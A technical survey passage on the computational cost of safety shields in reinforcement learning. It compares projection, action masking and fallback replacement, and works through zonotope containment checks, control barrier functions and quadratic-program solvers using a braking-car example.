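# The computational cost of safety shields in reinforcement learning: projection, action masking and fallback actions

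## What a safety shield computes at each step

A safety shield sits between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment and lets through only the actions it has verified as safe. The agent cannot guarantee safety on its own because it learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward from the environment, and over many rounds shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more, so it has to try actions before it knows what they do. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even an agent acting on the best of its current knowledge may choose an unsafe action.

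Control engineers have developed similar components over several decades, and call them safety filters or run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that works with a human pilot in place of the agent. In May 2016, it rolled an F-16 level and pulled it out of a dive after the student pilot passed out. A shield must run again for each proposed action, whether a human or an agent proposes it, so the computation recurs for as long as the machine operates.

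### States, actions and the control period

At each step the agent receives a state s, a list of N numbers that describes the machine and its surroundings (for a car, perhaps position and speed). Its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action a from the action set A. A may be finite, with |A| discrete actions, or continuous, in which case an action consists of d numbers such as motor torques. The machine holds the chosen action for one control period, then the cycle repeats. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines the control rate as how often a robot can update its input by completing a whole control cycle. At 50 cycles a second, the policy and the shield must share a control period of 20 milliseconds.

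A state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues work out a simple case in which a car drives straight at a wall, and its motor and brakes limit its acceleration u to between −1 and 1. Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so a car at distance D from the wall cannot stop in time once v exceeds √(2D). The remaining states form a control invariant set, meaning that from each of them some available action keeps the car inside the set. An action is safe if it leads only to states in this set.

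The shield's test for this is the safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if it can verify action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The actions that pass make up the verified safe action set:

A_φ(s) = {a ∈ A : φ(s, a) = 1}

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) allows the safety function to reject some safe actions but never to accept an unsafe one. Every accepted action leads only to states that again have at least one accepted action, so by induction a system that starts in such a state always has a safe next move. This guarantee requires a model that covers the machine's real behaviour, including disturbances. The function may test the next states against a set computed in advance or predict the motion over a horizon of H steps, and the amount of computation can differ greatly between the two.

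For example, suppose the car is at distance 1 from the wall with speed 1, and the control period is 0.5. Holding acceleration u for one period leaves the car with speed 1 + 0.5u at distance 0.5 − 0.125u. It can still stop if (1 + 0.5u)² ≤ 2(0.5 − 0.125u). Within the limits of the motor and brakes, this holds exactly when u ≤ 0. The verified safe action set is therefore [−1, 0], which means the car may coast or brake but not accelerate.

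### Projection, masking and replacement

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 published works that give hard safety guarantees during both training and use, and sorted them by what happens to the agent's action.

**Projection** executes the verified safe action closest to the one that the agent proposed:

ã = arg min over â of dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

If the agent in the car proposes an acceleration of 0.7, projection executes 0. In practice, a designer usually writes the condition φ(s, â) = 1 as m inequalities on the action. A common source of these inequalities is a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state. A constraint on its rate of change turns a limit on the state into a limit on the action. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly and the distance is Euclidean, projection is a quadratic program (QP), which minimises a quadratic function under linear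 constraints.

**Replacement** leaves a verified action alone and swaps any other for a substitute ψ(s):

a_φ = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and a_φ = ψ(s) otherwise

The substitute need not resemble the proposed action. It may be a failsafe action, which is the single action a verified backup controller supplies (for the car, full braking at −1), or a random draw from the verified set (here, any value between −1 and 0). To draw at random, the shield must know the set or at least be able to sample from it. Krasowski and colleagues consider the failsafe action the only feasible option when computing the set online takes too long.

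**Masking** restricts the agent's choice beforehand. For discrete actions the shield sets the probability of each rejected action to zero and rescales the rest:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s), with the sum running over all a′ in A_φ(s)

Suppose the car has five possible accelerations, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The mask removes the last two, and the probabilities of the first three rise to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple version of masking that scales the whole action range into the verified set, provided that both are axis-aligned boxes with the same centre. In the car example, this would leave the agent unable to brake, because the full range [−1, 1] is centred at 0 and the only box centred at 0 that fits into [−1, 0] is the point 0.

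Masking acts before the agent chooses an action, while projection and replacement act afterwards. Koenighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. The order affects the amount of computation because a post-shield handles only the action the agent proposes, while a mask has to cover every action the agent might pick.

### Checking and selecting

The computation at each step consists of checking which actions are safe and selecting which action the machine executes. Control theory makes a similar distinction. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a safety filter as a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed action when the monitor rejects it.

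| Shield | Acts | Checking | Selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | after the choice | build m constraints on the action | solve an optimisation problem in d dimensions |
| Masking, discrete actions | before the choice | call φ once for each of the \|A\| actions | rescale the policy and draw from it |
| Replacement, failsafe action | after the choice | call φ once | evaluate the backup controller if the check fails |

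If one call to φ takes c units of compute and evaluating the backup controller takes b, masking takes about |A| × c per step, since rescaling the probabilities takes very little by comparison. Replacement takes c when the proposal passes and c + b when it fails. If φ has to simulate a vehicle over many time steps, c dominates both totals, and the correction method affects them mainly through how many times it calls φ.

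Projection fits the division less neatly. The solver may never call φ as a yes-or-no test, because the constraints already specify which actions are safe. But the shield still has to compute those constraints, and for a new state that can mean evaluating a barrier function and its gradient or computing a reachable set (all the states the system could occupy after an action, given bounded disturbances). A timing that covers only the solver omits this computation.

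### Growth, elapsed time and deadlines

A growth rate describes how computation time rises with problem size, but omits the constant factor. Masking time grows linearly with |A|, yet with 20 actions and a check that takes 10 microseconds, masking takes only 0.2 milliseconds. A replacement shield whose single check takes 5 milliseconds takes 25 times as long, although its time does not grow with |A|. Elapsed time, measured for one program on one machine, can be long even when the problem is too small for growth to matter. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that projection onto the boundary of the safe set made training at least four times slower on a pendulum, which has a single action dimension.

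Average and worst-case computation also differ. If a share p of the agent's proposals fails the check, replacement takes c + p × b on average but c + b in the worst step. Projection can also save time by skipping the solver whenever the proposal is already safe. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Richard Cheng and co-workers in which a neural network first shifts the proposal by an estimate of the needed correction, after which the action is often safe and no optimisation is necessary. This shortens the typical step, but not a step in which the estimate is off and the solver still has to run.

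For training in simulation, the relevant measure is the average computation time per step, since a slow step only delays the run. On a moving machine, each step has a deadline. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) summarises the industrial standards as requiring safety functions to work correctly and within the required time. To guarantee this, a designer needs the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take on the given hardware. The longest time measured in tests does not provide this bound, because the tests may have missed the slowest case.

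A designer can also do some of the work offline, before the machine starts. With finitely many states, the designer can work backwards from the unsafe ones and mark every state from which the environment could force a failure. Koenighofer and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the size of the state graph, after which the shield is ready to use. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, computes the risk of every state-action pair while building the shield, then gives the agent a list of permitted and forbidden actions at each step. Masking still goes through |A| entries online, but each entry requires only a lookup instead of a verification.

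For continuous states, such a table is often infeasible. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. An explicit check tests the state against a safe set computed in advance. This usually takes little computation online, but finding the set can become intractable for complex, high-dimensional systems. An implicit check doesn't need a full description of the safe set, but it must simulate the backup controller from the current state at every step. The online time of an explicit check is therefore a poor measure of total computation unless the offline computation is reported with it.

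### Why a late safe action can be unsafe

The shield evaluates the safety function for a particular state, but the machine keeps moving during the computation, so the chosen action may no longer be safe when it is applied. If the car coasts for its first control period, as the verified set allows, it is then at distance 0.5 with speed 1. Its braking distance is exactly 0.5, so full braking is the only safe action left. If the shield takes 0.1 time units to compute this and the car keeps coasting in the meantime, braking starts at distance 0.4 and the car hits the wall at a speed of about 0.45.

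A designer can allow for computation delay by checking safety at the state in which the action will take effect. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) treats the total delay, including computation time, as a whole number n of control periods. The controller uses the stored inputs from the last n periods to predict the system's state when the new action arrives, and applies the safety constraint to that state. This restores the safety guarantee if the delay is known, but adds a prediction to every step. A computation that sometimes takes much longer than usual makes this assumption less reliable, which is another reason to bound the worst-case computation time.

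A slow shield also has to intervene earlier if it allows for its own delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) studies late information about the state, which causes much the same problem. It observes that if the agent can stay safe from a given state under a long delay, it can also do so under a shorter one. Lengthening the delay can therefore remove states from the safe set but never add any. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, likewise requires enough lead time for sensing and switching before a backup controller takes over.

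### Three claims about cost

Krasowski and colleagues briefly compare the computational complexity of the three shields in their discussion, but first warn that it "highly depends on the scenario-specific implementation".

They claim that projection has polynomial complexity if the optimisation problem can be written as a quadratic program, and cite Vavasis for the proof. This condition excludes many systems with nonlinear constraints. They consider guaranteeing that a solution always exists the main difficulty in implementing projection, and report that small numerical errors made some of their own problems infeasible. When that happens, the shield has to fall back on an earlier solution or a failsafe controller, so its worst-case step may include both a failed optimisation and a replacement.

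They write that the complexity of masking discrete actions "apparently" scales linearly with the number of actions, O(|A|). They claim that replacement has constant complexity in |A|, but only in the ideal case, for example with a failsafe controller. A replacement shield that first determines the entire set of safe actions has the same complexity in |A| as masking. They give no general rate for continuous safe action sets and say that the complexity depends on the task.

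These claims are not enough to rank the three methods, because their bounds depend on different quantities. The bound for projection is polynomial in the size of the quadratic program, and so in d and m, while the other two bounds are in |A|, which has no finite value in a continuous action space. None of the bounds specifies how much computation a single check takes, and a method that is "constant in |A|" may still need far more computation per check as the state dimension N or the horizon H grows. The paper supports the claims by argument, since its main experiments compare the shields by reward, safety violations and frequency of intervention rather than computation time. A polynomial bound can hold both for a solver that finishes in microseconds and for one that overruns a 20-millisecond control period, so distinguishing them requires proven time limits or measurements on actual hardware.

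## How costly it is to check whether an action is safe

Masking calls the safety function φ for every discrete action, and replacement calls it once. Each call can take as little time as a table lookup or as much as a simulation of many steps, depending on how the designer describes the safe states and how much of the work is done before the machine starts. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the usual procedure is to compute a set that contains every state the action could lead to, then verify that this set lies inside the safe states.

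### Testing a reachable set against half-spaces

In their own experiments, Krasowski and colleagues computed a control invariant set in advance for a simulated quadrotor with six state dimensions. They wrote the set as a list of k half-spaces, {s : Cs ≤ q}. Each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of q, is one linear inequality, and a state is safe if it satisfies all k of them. For each action they then computed the reachable set at the next time step as a zonotope, a centrally symmetric polytope of the form

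Z = {c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1}

Here c is the centre, and the p columns of G are the generators, which are the directions in which the state can deviate from the centre. In a plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon.

The zonotope lies inside the safe set if none of its points violates any of the inequalities. For row i, the worst point maximises Cᵢc + Σⱼ βⱼCᵢgⱼ, where gⱼ is the j-th generator. Each βⱼ appears in only one term, so the maximum has βⱼ = 1 where Cᵢgⱼ is positive and βⱼ = −1 where it is negative. This gives Cᵢc + Σⱼ |Cᵢgⱼ|, and all rows together give the test

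Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

where the absolute value applies to each entry and 1 is a vector of ones. The test is exact, since it passes if and only if the whole zonotope is inside the safe set.

In the example of the car that drives towards a wall, disturbances can shift its distance D by up to 0.05 and its speed v by up to 0.1 during one control period. The car can stop from any state with D ≥ v²/2. This boundary is curved, but for speeds between 0 and 2 the two linear inequalities 0.5v − D ≤ 0 and 1.5v − D ≤ 1 admit only states from which the car can stop. From distance 1 and speed 1, an acceleration of −0.5 brings the centre to distance 0.5625 and speed 0.75. The left side of the first inequality is then −0.1875, and the generators add 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, which gives −0.0875. This is below 0 and the second inequality also holds, so the action passes. If the car coasts instead, the left side of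 the first inequality is 0 at the centre and 0.1 with the disturbance, so the test rejects coasting.

To count operations, note that the test multiplies C, which has k rows and N columns, by the centre and the p generators. This takes kN(p + 1) multiplications and k(N − 1)(p + 1) additions. The absolute values, sums and comparisons take another k(2p + 1) operations, for a total of

k(2N(p + 1) + p)

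The time therefore grows in proportion to k, N and p. With N = 6 and p = 20, a box-shaped safe set has 12 half-spaces (k = 12), and the test takes 3,264 operations, or about 3 microseconds on a processor that performs a billion operations per second.

If the dynamics are linear and the disturbance bounds are fixed, the action moves only the centre. The designer can then compute |CG|1 offline, and the shield needs about 2kN operations per action. The test also becomes k linear inequalities in the action, which is the form that projection uses. Projection therefore takes more computation when the safe set has many half-spaces, because k becomes the number of constraints m in the optimisation problem.

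### Why converting a zonotope to half-spaces is the obstacle

The test assumes that the half-spaces are available. Krasowski and colleagues computed the invariant set with an algorithm that returns generators instead, so they had to convert the generators to half-spaces. They report that this conversion takes too much computation for higher-dimensional systems.

The difficulty comes from the number of facets, or flat faces, of the zonotope, because each facet contributes one half-space. A facet of an N-dimensional zonotope has N − 1 dimensions, so spanning it takes N − 1 generators. Each choice of N − 1 generators can produce two facets on opposite sides. A safe zonotope with r generators therefore has at most 2·C(r, N − 1) facets, where C(r, N − 1) is the number of ways to choose N − 1 of the r generators. Kulmburg and Althoff note in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment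 Problem* that some zonotopes reach this bound.

With 20 generators in 6 dimensions, the bound is 2·C(20, 5) = 2 × 15,504 = 31,008 facets. The centre and generators consist of 126 numbers, while the half-space list has 217,056. If the reachable set also has 20 generators, the test takes 8.4 million operations, or 8.4 milliseconds on the same processor. One check fits into a 20-millisecond control period, but a mask over 20 actions would take about 168 milliseconds unless the actions can share the term |CG|1.

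The explicit check is thus slow but still possible in six dimensions. With r = 2N generators, however, the bound rises from 1,584 facets at N = 6 to 335,920 at N = 10 and about 291 million at N = 15. Kulmburg and Althoff tested their half-space method on random zonotopes, using a computer with 24 GB of memory. It produced no results above 10 dimensions, where it would have needed about 800 GB, and most of its running time went into the conversion. A designer whose safe set never changes can do the conversion once, offline, but the shield must still store every half-space and test each one online.

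### Checking containment without half-spaces

The shield could instead keep the safe set in generator form. It then has to solve the zonotope containment problem, which means deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another given only their generators.

It is easy to check whether a single point lies in the safe zonotope. It does if some combination of the generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1, leads to it from the centre. Kulmburg and Althoff find the combination whose largest coefficient, in absolute value, is as small as possible. They use linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and need O((r + 1)³) operations. For a whole reachable set, testing the corners is enough, because the required coefficient is a convex function of the point and reaches its maximum at a corner. But a zonotope with p generators can have up to 2ᵖ corners if the dimension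 is high enough, so p = 20 can require more than a million linear programs.

Kulmburg and Althoff proved that checking whether the reachable set lies inside the safe set is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general unless P = NP. A single point of the reachable set outside the safe set disproves containment, and one linear program can confirm that the point is outside, but there is probably not always such a short proof of containment. Their reduction uses a cube as the reachable set, so the problem is hard even when that set is very simple. If N is fixed, an exact algorithm can run in polynomial time, but the number of facets it handles still grows roughly as r to the power N − 1.

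How hard it is to check containment depends more on how the sets are described than on their shape. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* that the check takes polynomial time when the outer set is given as a list of half-spaces. The half-space test uses such a list, but converting a zonotope to this form makes the list exponentially long, so the difficulty shifts to offline computation and memory use.

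A shield can avoid the hard problem by accepting a test that is sometimes too strict. Sadraddini and Tedrake proposed one in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019). Let H_s be the generator matrix of the safe set, and suppose for now that both sets have the same centre. The test looks for a matrix X with

G = H_s X, where the absolute values in each row of X sum to at most 1

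Any point Gβ of the reachable set then equals H_s(Xβ). Every entry of β lies between −1 and 1, so every entry of Xβ does too, and the point belongs to the safe set. Finding X takes one linear program. If the two sets have different centres, the difference is added as one more generator of the reachable set.

If no such X exists, the reachable set may still lie inside the safe set. This error doesn't compromise safety, because it can only make the shield reject safe actions. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, proved that the test overestimates how much the safe set would have to grow to contain the reachable set by a factor of at most √p, or about 4.5 for 20 generators. The test is exact when the safe set is a parallelotope, the higher-dimensional form of a parallelogram. In practice the error seems to be much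 smaller than the bound, since Kulmburg and Althoff found that the test gave the correct answer for every pair of zonotopes in their main runtime comparisons.

Kulmburg and colleagues give the running time as O((pr)^3.5), or O((pN)^3.5) for an equivalent form of the program. These rates omit constant factors, so they allow only a rough comparison with the half-space test. For N = 6 and 20 generators in each set, the second rate gives about 19 million operations, compared with 8.4 million for the half-space test, so there is little reason to avoid the conversion. For N = 15 and 30 generators in each set, the figures are about 2 billion for the linear program and 280 billion for the half-space test. The linear program is worth using only when the facet list is too long, and even then 2 billion operations would take seconds on the processor above.

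Kulmburg and Althoff also tried a global search for a point in the reachable set that lies outside the safe set. The search was faster than the linear program when such a point existed, and they suggest running both in parallel. In a shield, the search can only speed up rejections, because failing to find such a point doesn't prove that the action is safe. The shield still has to wait for the linear program before it accepts an action.

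### Growth with the number of state dimensions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is not restricted to polytopes. It computes a value for every state, which measures how close the system comes to the unsafe set under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. A program stores this value on a grid of states and works backwards in time, updating each grid point from its neighbours. Online, the shield mainly looks up the value at the current or predicted state.

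The grid causes the exponential growth. With 100 points along each state dimension, it has 10,000 points for two dimensions, 100 million for four and a trillion for six. Storing one 8-byte value per point takes 0.8 GB for four dimensions and 8 TB for six, and each further dimension multiplies memory and computation by 100. Krasowski and colleagues, citing Chen and Tomlin, consider the method infeasible above four state dimensions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2023) adds that one such framework needs a separate backward computation for each unsafe set. However, the method can handle safe sets of any shape, including non-convex ones.

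Set-based reachability needs no grid because it computes a set that bounds the states the system can reach from one starting state. The set can be stored as a centre and a list of vectors, called generators, that describe its extent. For a linear system, each time step multiplies the centre and every generator by an N × N matrix, then adds new generators for the disturbance. Multiplying one vector by the matrix takes N² scalar multiplications. If the starting state is known exactly, N = 6 and each step adds two generators, 50 steps take 36 × 2,500 = 90,000 scalar multiplications. Doubling N quadruples this count but squares the number of points in a grid.

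Doubling the horizon H also multiplies the work by four in this example, since later steps have more generators to move. A designer can limit the number of generators by enclosing the set in a simpler zonotope, but the enclosure is larger, so the shield rejects more safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues report that complexity grows polynomially with N for most set representations. The Hamilton-Jacobi grid covers every state after one offline computation, while the reachable set covers only one starting state and has to be recomputed in every control period.

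Each step takes more computation when the dynamics are nonlinear. Kochdumper and colleagues enclose the equations of motion in a polynomial plus an error set, and represent the resulting reachable set as a polynomial zonotope, which can be non-convex. Their method computes this set for all available actions at once and keeps track of which action leads to which part of it.

Their running example has two states and two inputs, and an unsafe region that the system must avoid after one second. The reachability computation expresses the final state as a polynomial in the inputs. For the input (−0.5, 1), the polynomial gives the state (3.4, 1.2), which is inside the unsafe region. For (−1, 1), it gives (3.31, 0.7), which is outside even after allowing for the disturbance. Testing each further input takes only a few dozen operations. The total is one large computation plus a small one per action,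 so multiplying the time of a full check by |A| would greatly overestimate it.

### Cheap online tests with costly preparation

A control barrier function (CBF) can make the online test very short. For the car, h = 2D − v² is positive whenever the car can stop with distance to spare. Its rate of change under acceleration u is −2v(1 + u), and the CBF condition requires this rate to be at least −αh for a chosen α > 0. At distance 1 and speed 1, with α = 2, the condition simplifies to u ≤ 0. In general, once the shield has the gradient of h and the terms of the model, one test takes about N(d + 1) multiplications.

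The function h was easy to find here because the braking distance has a simple formula. Krasowski and colleagues cite a result by Ames and co-workers that finding a CBF can take time that grows exponentially with the system's dimension. Kochdumper and colleagues write that a suitable CBF is especially hard to find when obstacles move, and that CBFs often exclude many safe states.

The choice of α also matters. With α = 4, the condition allows the car to accelerate fully, but doing so for a control period of 0.5 would bring it to speed 1.5 at distance 0.375, where it can no longer stop. The condition guarantees safety only if it holds continuously, so a digital controller needs an extra margin for the time between updates.

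Model checking also does much of its computation in advance. It checks rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "after a warning, the machine stays below walking speed until an operator clears it". The designer translates the rule into an automaton that records how far the sequence of events has progressed, and combines it with a finite model of the machine. Krasowski and colleagues describe the offline construction as exponential in the number of discrete states and the online check as linear in that number, with exponential growth in the length of the formula. They conclude that the method suits only small discrete state spaces.

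The linear time that Koenighofer and colleagues give for computing a shield covers only working backwards through a state graph that already exists. The graph can be very large. A machine described by 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and each additional variable doubles the number.

### Simulating the backup controller

An implicit check requires less preparation. The shield simulates the proposed action for one control period, then the backup controller for the rest of the horizon. It accepts the action if every simulated state is safe and the last one is in a terminal set where the machine can remain indefinitely.

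The online time is roughly H times the time per simulation step. For the car, the terminal set consists of the states at rest, and braking from speed v takes v time units. With simulation steps of 0.01, the shield needs 100 steps at speed 1 and 200 at speed 2. If the designer fixes H at 100 to meet a deadline, the shield must reject actions that lead to speeds above 1, even when the car could stop safely.

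Rejecting an action can take less time than accepting one, because the simulation may stop at the first unsafe state but must run to the end before the shield accepts an action. An agent that has learned to propose mostly safe actions will therefore require the full simulation more often.

Checking a single simulated trajectory also assumes that the model predicts the motion exactly. To cover bounded disturbances, the shield must compute reachable sets along the backup trajectory, which adds the growth in H described above. Hobbs and colleagues write that such online computation has recently become possible for non-trivial systems, and that this is one reason run time assurance has become more popular.

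| Check | Offline work | Online work | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant set, half-spaces | compute the set; a zonotope can need 2·C(r, N − 1) half-spaces | k(2N(p + 1) + p) operations per zonotope | polytopic safe sets, exactly |
| Invariant set, generators | compute the set | one linear program, O((pN)^3.5) | zonotopic safe sets, with some needless rejections |
| CBF | find h, possibly exponential in N | about N(d + 1) multiplications, plus evaluating h and the model | mostly systems in which the action enters linearly |
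| Hamilton-Jacobi | fill a grid, exponential in N | look up a value | safe sets of any shape, up to about four state dimensions |
| Set-based reachability | find a terminal set if the check must cover unlimited time | polynomial in N for most set representations, growing with H | nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances |
| Model checking | build an automaton, exponential in the number of states | linear in the number of states | temporal-logic rules on small discrete models |
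| Backup simulation | verify a backup controller and a terminal set | H simulation steps | states from which the backup controller works |

### Randomised, sampled and learned checks

Several newer methods are faster but don't guarantee a correct answer. In *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff propose two stochastic tests that quickly confirm or disprove containment with a certain probability.

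In 2026, Eisenbrand and colleagues developed a randomised algorithm that also works when the safe set is not a zonotope. It needs only a procedure for checking whether a given point is safe. The algorithm uses random directions to select points of the reachable set and tests them. It either finds an unsafe point or reports that the reachable set fits into an enlarged copy of the safe set, and this report is wrong with probability at most δ.

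To conclude that the reachable set fits into the original safe set, the shield would have to enlarge the reachable set by a factor proportional to √(N/log N) before the test, and would therefore reject some safe actions. Eisenbrand and colleagues proved that no algorithm limited to a polynomial number of point tests can achieve a better rate. Faster hardware cannot remove this limit, but a method that uses more information about the safe set might.

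The probability of error is easier to reduce. A shield that makes 50 checks per second makes 180,000 per hour. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the probability of at least one false report in an hour could be as high as 0.18. The required number of runs grows only with log(1/δ), so doubling the runs lowers δ to 10⁻¹² and the hourly probability to less than one in five million. Hobbs and colleagues mention that commercial aviation uses a threshold of one in a billion for an "extremely improbable" failure, and about 2.4 times the original runs would meet it. Some probability of error still remains, so such a check does not satisfy the definition of φ, which rules out false acceptance altogether.

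Sampling the system's behaviour produces a different kind of error. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) study systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball that a player must keep in the air. They divide the states into small cells and determine which cells each action can lead to. Computing these transitions rigorously is undecidable in general, so no amount of offline time would suffice. They therefore simulate each action from selected states in every cell.

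If the samples miss a dangerous transition from a cell, the finished shield may accept the unsafe action every time the system returns to that cell. Repeating the online check does not help, because the error is in the stored table. Brorholt and colleagues report strong statistical evidence of safety in their experiments, but state that they cannot give hard guarantees.

A neural network that replaces φ has the same weakness, since it can perform well on test data and still accept unsafe actions in some region. The guarantee holds if the network's output is only a proposal and the final decision depends on an exact check. The method by Cheng and co-workers works this way, since the CBF constraints determine which action the machine executes. In principle, the linear program for zonotopes could be divided similarly. A network could predict the matrix X, and the shield would only have to confirm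 that G = H_s X and that the row sums are at most 1. For 20 generators in each set and six dimensions, this takes about 2,500 multiplications, far fewer than finding X. The predicted X would have to satisfy the equation exactly, or the shield would have to account for the remaining error.

Running an exact check in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) preserves the guarantee, provided that the program also controls rounding errors. The half-space test suits a GPU because its rows are independent, so 31,008 facets can be divided among many processor cores. Parallel hardware helps less when the computation and memory a method needs grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions. On a Hamilton-Jacobi grid with 100 points per dimension, hardware with 100 times the speed and memory can handle only one more dimension.

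## Projection: worst-case cost of the optimisation problem

Projection finds the verified safe action closest to the agent's proposal, and its difficulty depends mainly on the shape of the set of verified safe actions. If linear inequalities describe the set, the problem is a quadratic program solvable in polynomial time, and with a single inequality a short formula gives the answer. Obstacles and nonlinear dynamics can produce sets for which no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the closest action in polynomial time.

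### From a barrier function to a quadratic program

Control engineers usually write the action as u and keep the letter a for the coefficients of a constraint. In a control-affine system, the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)u

Here f(s) is the motion without any action, and the N × d matrix g(s) describes how each action dimension changes the state. A CBF h then changes at the rate ∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)u), which must be at least −αh(s). In a given state, everything in this condition except u is a known number, so it reduces to one linear inequality:

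aᵀu ≥ b, with a = g(s)ᵀ∇h(s) and b = −∇h(s)·f(s) − αh(s)

For the car driving towards a wall, where h = 2D − v², this gives a = −2v and b = 2v − αh.

A system with several safety conditions has one such inequality for each, and the limits of the motors add up to 2d more. If the agent proposes u₀ and the inequalities number m in total, the shield solves

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to aᵢᵀu ≥ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

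Minimising half the squared Euclidean distance gives the same action as minimising the distance itself. This objective expands to the quadratic ½uᵀu − u₀ᵀu plus a constant. Since the constraints are linear, the problem is a quadratic program (QP).

### Convex and non-convex quadratic programs

A general QP minimises ½uᵀQu + cᵀu for some symmetric matrix Q. The problem is convex if Q has no negative eigenvalues, so that the objective does not curve downwards in any direction. A solver that finds a local minimum of a convex problem has also found a global one.

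Krasowski and colleagues cite Vavasis for the claim that projection takes polynomial time, but Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan (1980) first proved this for convex QPs in *The polynomial solvability of convex quadratic programming*, using the ellipsoid method. This method starts with an ellipsoid that contains the solution, cuts it in half, and encloses the half with the solution in a smaller ellipsoid. Each cut reduces the volume by a guaranteed factor, which limits the number of cuts.

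Non-convex QPs are much harder. If the objective curves downwards in every direction, its minimum over a polytope lies at a corner, and a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners. Fu, Luo and Ye (1998) attribute the proof that such problems are NP-complete to Sahni (1974). Pardalos and Vavasis (1991) showed that QPs are NP-hard even when the objective curves downwards in only one direction. Ahmadi (2020) showed that finding a local minimum is also hard in general.

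These hardness results don't apply to the QP above. Its objective measures distance from the proposal, so its matrix Q is the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1. Only the constraints can make projection non-convex, so the problem is always convex if the safety condition can be written as linear inequalities.

Even for a convex QP, the polynomial bound is of little use for guaranteeing that a solver meets a deadline. Complexity theorists measure the size of a QP by the number of bits needed to write down its data, as Ahmadi notes. *An extension of Karmarkar's projective algorithm for convex quadratic programming* presents a method that takes O(Ln) iterations of O(Ln³) arithmetic operations each, for n variables and L bits. With 10 variables and 10,000 bits (about 156 numbers in double precision), this comes to 10¹² operations if the constant factors are 1, or about 17 minutes at a billion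 operations per second. Actual solvers are far faster, so the bound mainly rules out exponential growth.

### Interior-point and active-set methods

An interior-point method replaces the constraints with a penalty that rises without limit as the action approaches the boundary of the safe set. It minimises

½‖u − u₀‖² − μ Σ log(aᵢᵀu − bᵢ)

for a positive number μ, then lowers μ and repeats. As μ approaches zero, the penalty matters only very close to the boundary, and the minimum approaches the projected action. At each iteration the solver approximates this function by a quadratic and solves a system of d linear equations.

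To guarantee convergence, the solver may reduce μ only to roughly 1 − 1/√m of its previous value in each iteration. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as √m, so quadrupling the number of constraints doubles it. Gould and Toint give the best known bound on iterations as √max(m, n) times the length of the data in bits. They add that in practice the number of iterations seems hardly to depend on the size of the problem.

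Each iteration takes about md² multiplications to set up the linear system and about d³ to solve it. A shield with two action dimensions and the 31,008 half-spaces of the earlier zonotope example needs about 124,000 multiplications to set up the system and fewer than ten to solve it. A safe set with many half-spaces can therefore make projection slow even when there are only two action dimensions.

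Active-set methods search for the subset of constraints that limit the solution. These active constraints hold with equality, so once the solver has identified them, it can find the action by solving one linear system. It starts with a guess at the active set, solves the corresponding system, and then adds a constraint that the result violates or removes one that restricts the action unnecessarily.

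The number of possible sets of active constraints grows quickly with problem size. Arnström and Axehill (2022) write in *Lift, Partition, and Project* that the worst-case computation is exponential in the number of variables, but that solvers often need far less in practice. An active-set solver can start from the active constraints of the previous control period, which often need few changes. For linear controllers, certification methods can compute the true worst case in advance.

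The exponential worst case also matters less when the number of action dimensions, d, is small, because at most d linearly independent constraints are needed to determine the projected action. With 20 constraints and four action dimensions, there are 6,196 combinations of up to four constraints, compared with about a million subsets in total. A program could try all of these combinations, solving a system of at most four equations for each. With the same 20 constraints and 20 action dimensions, the limit of d constraints doesn't exclude any subset.

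### One constraint and motor limits

With one constraint and no limits on the action, the closest safe action lies straight across the boundary from the proposal, in the direction of a:

u* = u₀ + a · max(0, b − aᵀu₀) / ‖a‖²

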